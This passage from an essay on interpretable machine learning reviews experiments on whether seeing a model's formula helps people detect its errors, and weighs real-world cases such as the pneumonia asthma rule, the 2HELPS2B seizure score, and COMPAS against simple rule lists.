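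Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two explanations. One is information overload, in which people who are busy with the numbers in the formula may overlook the odd layout. The other is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number you have just seen. In the first two experiments, people made their final estimate with their guess of the model's prediction still on the screen. Those who could simulate the model well had guessed a high number, while those who couldn't see the formula often assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout and guessed too low. In the third experiment, people saw their own first estimate of the price instead, and the formula no longer made any measurable difference.

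To test the first explanation, a fourth experiment with 800 people removed the guessing step and used only the two-feature model. Half the participants saw a message in red pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers also added an even more unusual apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet.

The table shows, in standard deviations, how much closer people stayed to the inflated prediction when they could see the formula. These values are calculated from the published test statistics.

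| Experiment | 726 square feet | 350 square feet |
|---|---|---|
| 1: New York prices | 0.19 | – |
| 2: Lower prices | 0.34 | – |
| 3: Own estimate first | 0.01 | – |
| 4: No message | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| 4: Message about the layout | 0.00 | 0.16 |

Without the message, the effect appeared even though there was no guess on the screen, so anchoring on the guess can't be the whole explanation. With the message, the effect disappeared for one apartment and was no longer statistically significant for the other. This fits the overload account but doesn't prove it, because the message also included an instruction to take the unusual layout into account. That instruction could have changed the estimates of people who had noticed the layout but trusted the formula anyway. Asking participants afterwards whether they had noticed the extra bathrooms would help distinguish between these explanations.

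The evidence from the apartment with two bathrooms, which was real, is less clear. In each of the first two experiments, people who saw a formula estimated the apartment's price less accurately, yet they didn't stay significantly closer to the model's prediction. These results are hard to reconcile, because any estimate between the true price and the prediction gets closer to the prediction as it gets further from the true price.

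Where showing the formula did harm, the effect was 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations, much smaller than the benefit for simulation, which was about 0.9 or 1.0. But most people would expect the formula to make the model's mistakes easier to notice. Being able to simulate the model didn't protect people from its mistakes, so a test of simulation can't replace a test of error detection.

The formula did help Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues themselves find the model's weakness. They saw that it put an unreasonably high value on extra bathrooms, and they designed the unusual apartments accordingly. They had time to study the whole formula and were looking for faults, while participants were looking at one apartment after another. Simple models may therefore be more useful to someone who checks a model before release than to someone who has to catch its mistakes in daily use.

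We know even less about trees. In the tasks that Slack, Piltaver and Lage used to measure accuracy, an answer was correct if it followed from the model or the rules. Their results therefore can't show whether people notice when a tree makes a wrong prediction, and they give no basis for predicting error detection from the number of leaves. In the first three apartment experiments, the number of features had no strong effect on error detection.

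### Making better decisions

In both of the first two experiments, participants with any version of the model estimated the prices of ordinary apartments more accurately than those without one, but less accurately than the model alone. Participants who saw the formula of the two-feature model were no more accurate than those who used the eight-feature model with its formula hidden. Among participants with a model, those who saw the eight-feature formula were the least accurate, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

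The pattern reversed for the real apartment with two bathrooms. It had sold for $649,000, and the two-feature model overpriced it by $541,000. People with a model did better than the model but worse than people without one. How much a model helps overall therefore depends on how often such cases come up and how serious the mistakes are.

On this evidence, the number of features is a poor predictor of how well people decide, since reducing it from eight to two helped only when people could see the formula. The participants were laypeople pricing apartments with a linear formula, and doctors or loan officers using a decision tree might do better or worse. People who saw the two-feature version may also have distrusted it because it left out six facts they could see.

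Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest warning people about unusual cases, asking for their own estimate before showing the model's prediction, and hiding the model's workings until someone asks for them. The fourth experiment directly supports the warnings. The third gives weaker support for asking for an estimate first. The harm from visible formulas disappeared in that experiment, but it also differed from the earlier ones in other ways. None of the four experiments tested hiding the workings until someone asks, an approach that would let an auditor study the formula without showing it to everyone who prices apartments.

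## Records of simple models chosen for real decisions

Hospitals and courts can examine a model for months before using it, unlike the participants in the apartment experiments. Accounts of their projects show what people find when they have that much time. The best-known account is about pneumonia.

### Two comparisons of pneumonia models

In the 1990s, an American research project tested whether a model could help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital and which to treat at home. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight models that predicted death in hospital. They trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on another 4,352, of whom about 11% died.

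The researchers wanted to identify patients who could safely stay at home, so they counted deaths among the patients each model rated safest. Fewer than 1.5% of the patients in each model's safest 30% died. The models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other at every cutoff. The neural network used 46 features and about 600 weights, while another of the models, a logistic regression, used nine features and ten numbers, few enough for a paper form.

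A second comparison seems to favour the network much more. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, used data on 2,287 other patients to predict death, severe complications or emergency admission to intensive care. They measured AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who had such an outcome than to a random patient who didn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

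| Model | AUC, 800 training patients | AUC, 1,601 training patients |
|---|---|---|
| Best neural network | 0.862 | 0.863 |
| Standard neural network | 0.834 | 0.854 |
| Rule learner | 0.839 | 0.851 |
| Logistic regression | 0.829 | 0.774 |

The rule learner came within 0.012 of the best network, a difference that was not statistically significant. Later accounts often quote the larger gap, between the network's 0.86 and the logistic regression's 0.77, as the performance lost by using a readable model. But the final logistic regression had 102 features, so it was hardly simple, and it got worse with more data, perhaps because of how the researchers chose those features.

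### The asthma rule

Caruana, who worked on both comparisons, later explained why the project didn't use the network on patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), which he wrote with Lou and colleagues, reports that the rule learner found pneumonia patients with asthma less likely to die than others. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their risk to below the average. If doctors had used the model to decide whom to send home, they might have withheld the treatment that lowered that risk.

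The team assumed that the network had learned the same pattern. The 2015 paper calls this certain, while Caruana (2017) says only "probably" in a talk. They could have checked by running the network on the same patients with the asthma feature switched on and off. They knew several ways to repair the network, such as removing that feature or retraining without asthma patients, but they rejected the network because they didn't know what else it had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also get unusually intensive care and look safe as a result. The project went ahead with logistic regression, where the team could correct the asthma problem by changing one weight.

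Testing for accuracy would not have revealed the danger, because the larger dataset contained only patients who had been in hospital. A model that predicted a low risk of death for the asthma patients among them was correct.

The 2005 study's estimate of the network's benefits has a similar weakness. At one threshold, using the network would have sent 394 of 686 test patients home, and five of them (1.3%) had a dire outcome. Doctors actually treated 280 patients at home, and five of those (1.8%) had one. This makes the network look at least as safe while keeping more people out of hospital. But 132 of the 394 were actually treated in hospital. Cooper and colleagues state that they had to assume these patients would have done equally well at home, the same assumption that fails for asthma.

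### What the graphs showed and what clinicians had to add

In 2015 Caruana's group returned to the larger dataset with additive models.

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 |
| Additive model | 0.854 |
| Additive model with ten pairs of features | 0.858 |

The table doesn't include a neural network, but the paper puts the old network about 0.02 above logistic regression, which would make it roughly equal to the best additive model. So in this case, using a readable model sacrificed little or no accuracy.

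The additive model's graphs showed the asthma pattern again, along with lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect these patients, too, got earlier or more aggressive care. In a summary of a later talk, AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana says the team missed the chest pain and heart disease patterns in the 1990s because the rule learner had no rules about them.

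The simpler model could have done harm here if the team had read its rules, repaired the network for asthma and put it to use, because the other patterns might have remained in the network. The rules were useful for finding one fault but were a poor guide to everything the network might have learned. They weren't especially simple either. In the 1997 comparison, the rule learner's models averaged 204 rules, and a weighted vote settled conflicts between them. A doctor could spot a strange rule but would have had trouble working out how much it affected any one patient.

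A graph of the asthma effect also doesn't show why the risk is lower. Someone has to know how hospitals treat asthma and what the model is for. Caruana (2022) points out that the unrepaired model suits health insurers, who want to predict deaths under existing care. It becomes dangerous when doctors use it to change that care.

Clinicians also have to decide what should replace the faulty term. Suppose the model gives an asthma patient a 10% risk of death, and asthma contributes −0.3 to the score (the logarithm of the odds). Deleting that term raises the risk to 13%. Changing it to +0.5 raises the risk to 20%, which could easily change whether the patient is admitted. Clinicians can't tell from the data which is right, because the data include no asthma patients treated at home. Cooper and colleagues note that it would be unethical to get such data by sending severely ill patients home at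 random.

Graphs can reveal some faults in the data, but others are hard to see in any graph. An odd curve for heart rate led Caruana's group to discover that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, because the database stored both normal and missing values as zero. An analyst would learn of another fault from the description of the database. It recorded each patient's most abnormal findings from the first 48 hours in hospital, although doctors would need the prediction before admission. A patient whose breathing got worse on the second day would have looked sicker in the data than on arrival.

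Caruana's group also tried the method on a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The model matched boosted trees on AUC (0.783 against 0.784), but it had over 4,000 terms. That was too many to check the way the team had checked the pneumonia model, so the group showed the terms that mattered most for three individual patients. This may help a doctor understand a prediction, but a dangerous term could go unnoticed if it rarely ranked near the top.

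### Scores that reached patients

Hospitals have used a simple pneumonia score, the Pneumonia Severity Index, which comes from a logistic regression and uses 20 features to predict death within 30 days. Cooper and colleagues cite a controlled trial with 1,743 patients in which doctors who had the output of a mortality model used fewer hospital resources, with no harm to patients' well-being. This is stronger evidence than the asthma story because the trial had a comparison group. But the hospitals that used the score also adopted a standard antibiotic and treatment guidelines, so the result can't be attributed to the score alone. The trial also compared having a score with not having one, so it isn't evidence that a network would have done worse.

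The 2HELPS2B score estimates the risk of seizures in hospital patients whose brain activity doctors are monitoring. Struck and colleagues published it in 2017, having built it with a program that Ustun and Rudin developed to find accurate scores with small whole-number points. Doctors give two points for a pattern called brief rhythmic discharges and one point for each of five other findings, such as an earlier seizure. A total of 0 means a risk of about 5%, and a total of 6 or 7 means more than 95%.

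In 2020 the developers tested the score on 2,111 patients who were not in the data used to create it, and proposed how long to monitor people at each level of risk, starting with one hour for a score of 0. Testing on new patients is valuable, but it doesn't show whether patients recover better when doctors use the score.

### COMPAS and its simple rivals

COMPAS is a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that COMPAS had assessed more than a million offenders since 1998. Its formula is secret, so defendants can't check how it calculated their score.

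Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, compared COMPAS with a linear model that used only age and number of prior convictions. They also asked people on the internet to predict from short descriptions whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had collected the records in Broward County, Florida.

| Predictor | Accuracy |
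|---|---|
| COMPAS | 65% |
| Two-feature linear model | 67% |
| Majority vote of 20 laypeople | 67% |

Science News' *Are computers better than people at predicting who will commit another crime?* reports that all the models Dressel and Farid built, simple or complex, reached about the same low accuracy using two to seven features.

CORELS, a program that Angelino, Rudin and colleagues developed, learned an even shorter model from the same records. It searches for the best list of rules and can prove that no better list exists under its own scoring. Its rules for predicting a new arrest within two years are:

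1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The list is about as accurate as COMPAS, and it has the advantage that anyone can see what to object to. It flags a 20-year-old man with no prior offences solely because of his age and sex, and its prediction changes on his 21st birthday. A court that finds this unacceptable has other options, since Rudin and colleagues show 1,365 small trees that all come close to the best score on the COMPAS data.

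Much of the criticism of Dressel and Farid concerns their comparison. They describe COMPAS as using 137 features, but its owner replied that the risk score uses only six and the rest assess offenders' needs. If that is true, going from COMPAS to two features is a much smaller step than it sounds. Outsiders can't easily check the claim because the formula is secret. The comparison also doesn't show that a small model can replace a deep network, because nobody outside the company knows how complex COMPAS is.

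Other critics defend the accuracy of algorithms compared with laypeople. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, stress that the algorithm was more accurate than individual laypeople and that only groups of 20 equalled it, while a judge usually decides alone. Bansak (2019), in *Can non-experts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, compares predicted probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers and finds that statistical models do better than laypeople in important ways.

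*The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated Dressel and Farid's experiment and got nearly identical results, but algorithms beat people on three other datasets. Dressel and Farid had told participants after each answer whether they were right. The gap between algorithms and people was especially large without this immediate feedback, which judges rarely get. These findings are good reasons to doubt that laypeople can replace a statistical model, but they don't count against the two-feature model, which is itself statistical.

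An error in the data is a more serious problem for everyone who uses it. In 2019 Barenstein found that ProPublica had applied a two-year cutoff to people who did not reoffend but not to those who did, so the dataset contains too many reoffenders. Correcting this lowers the two-year reoffending rate from 45% to 36%. Predicting that nobody will reoffend is right 64% of the time in the corrected data, up from 55% in the original. Barenstein found that the correction barely changed COMPAS's accuracy, which is only slightly higher than 64%.

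Predicting "no" in every case would be useless to a judge, so this comparison mainly shows that accuracy is a poor measure here. It also makes the tie between COMPAS and its rivals less impressive, because a simple model that matches a weak predictor might still do much worse than a better one with richer data. All these comparisons use old records, so we don't know whether judges would make better decisions using the CORELS list.

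### The manhole project and what such accounts leave out

In the New York manhole project, engineers' comments on the readable models led to better data and more accurate predictions, though Rudin doesn't say how large the gain was. The complex methods the team had tried might have gained just as much from the corrected data. If so, the team needed a readable model to find the errors but not necessarily to make the final predictions. The same could apply to pneumonia, where an additive model can reveal suspicious patterns that engineers then look for in a network. This would be a good use for a simple model even when it is less accurate. Such a check can't guarantee that the network is safe, though, because the network may have learned patterns that the simple model can't represent.

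It is hard to say how often any of this happens, because people choose which projects to write about. A team that finds a deadly rule by reading its model has a memorable story, but a team that misses the rule and uses the model anyway may never learn of the mistake. The main sources also have a stake in the outcome, because Caruana develops additive models and Rudin develops sparse trees, rule lists and scores. This doesn't make their accounts untrue, and Caruana's is unusually open about what the rule learner missed. But both researchers are less likely to look for projects in which readability made no difference or gave people false confidence.

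The pneumonia and manhole accounts also lack a control group. Another team might have found the asthma problem by switching each feature of the network on and off and showing the results to a doctor. The manhole engineers might have found the same errors if someone had just asked them to go through the records.

Researchers could test this by giving many teams the same medical data, with several known traps in it, and randomly assigning each team either a readable model or a network with good testing tools. Each team would have a clinician and the same amount of time. Counting the traps each team found, and the harmless patterns it wrongly removed, would show how much of the benefit comes from the readable model and how much simply from having an expert look carefully.
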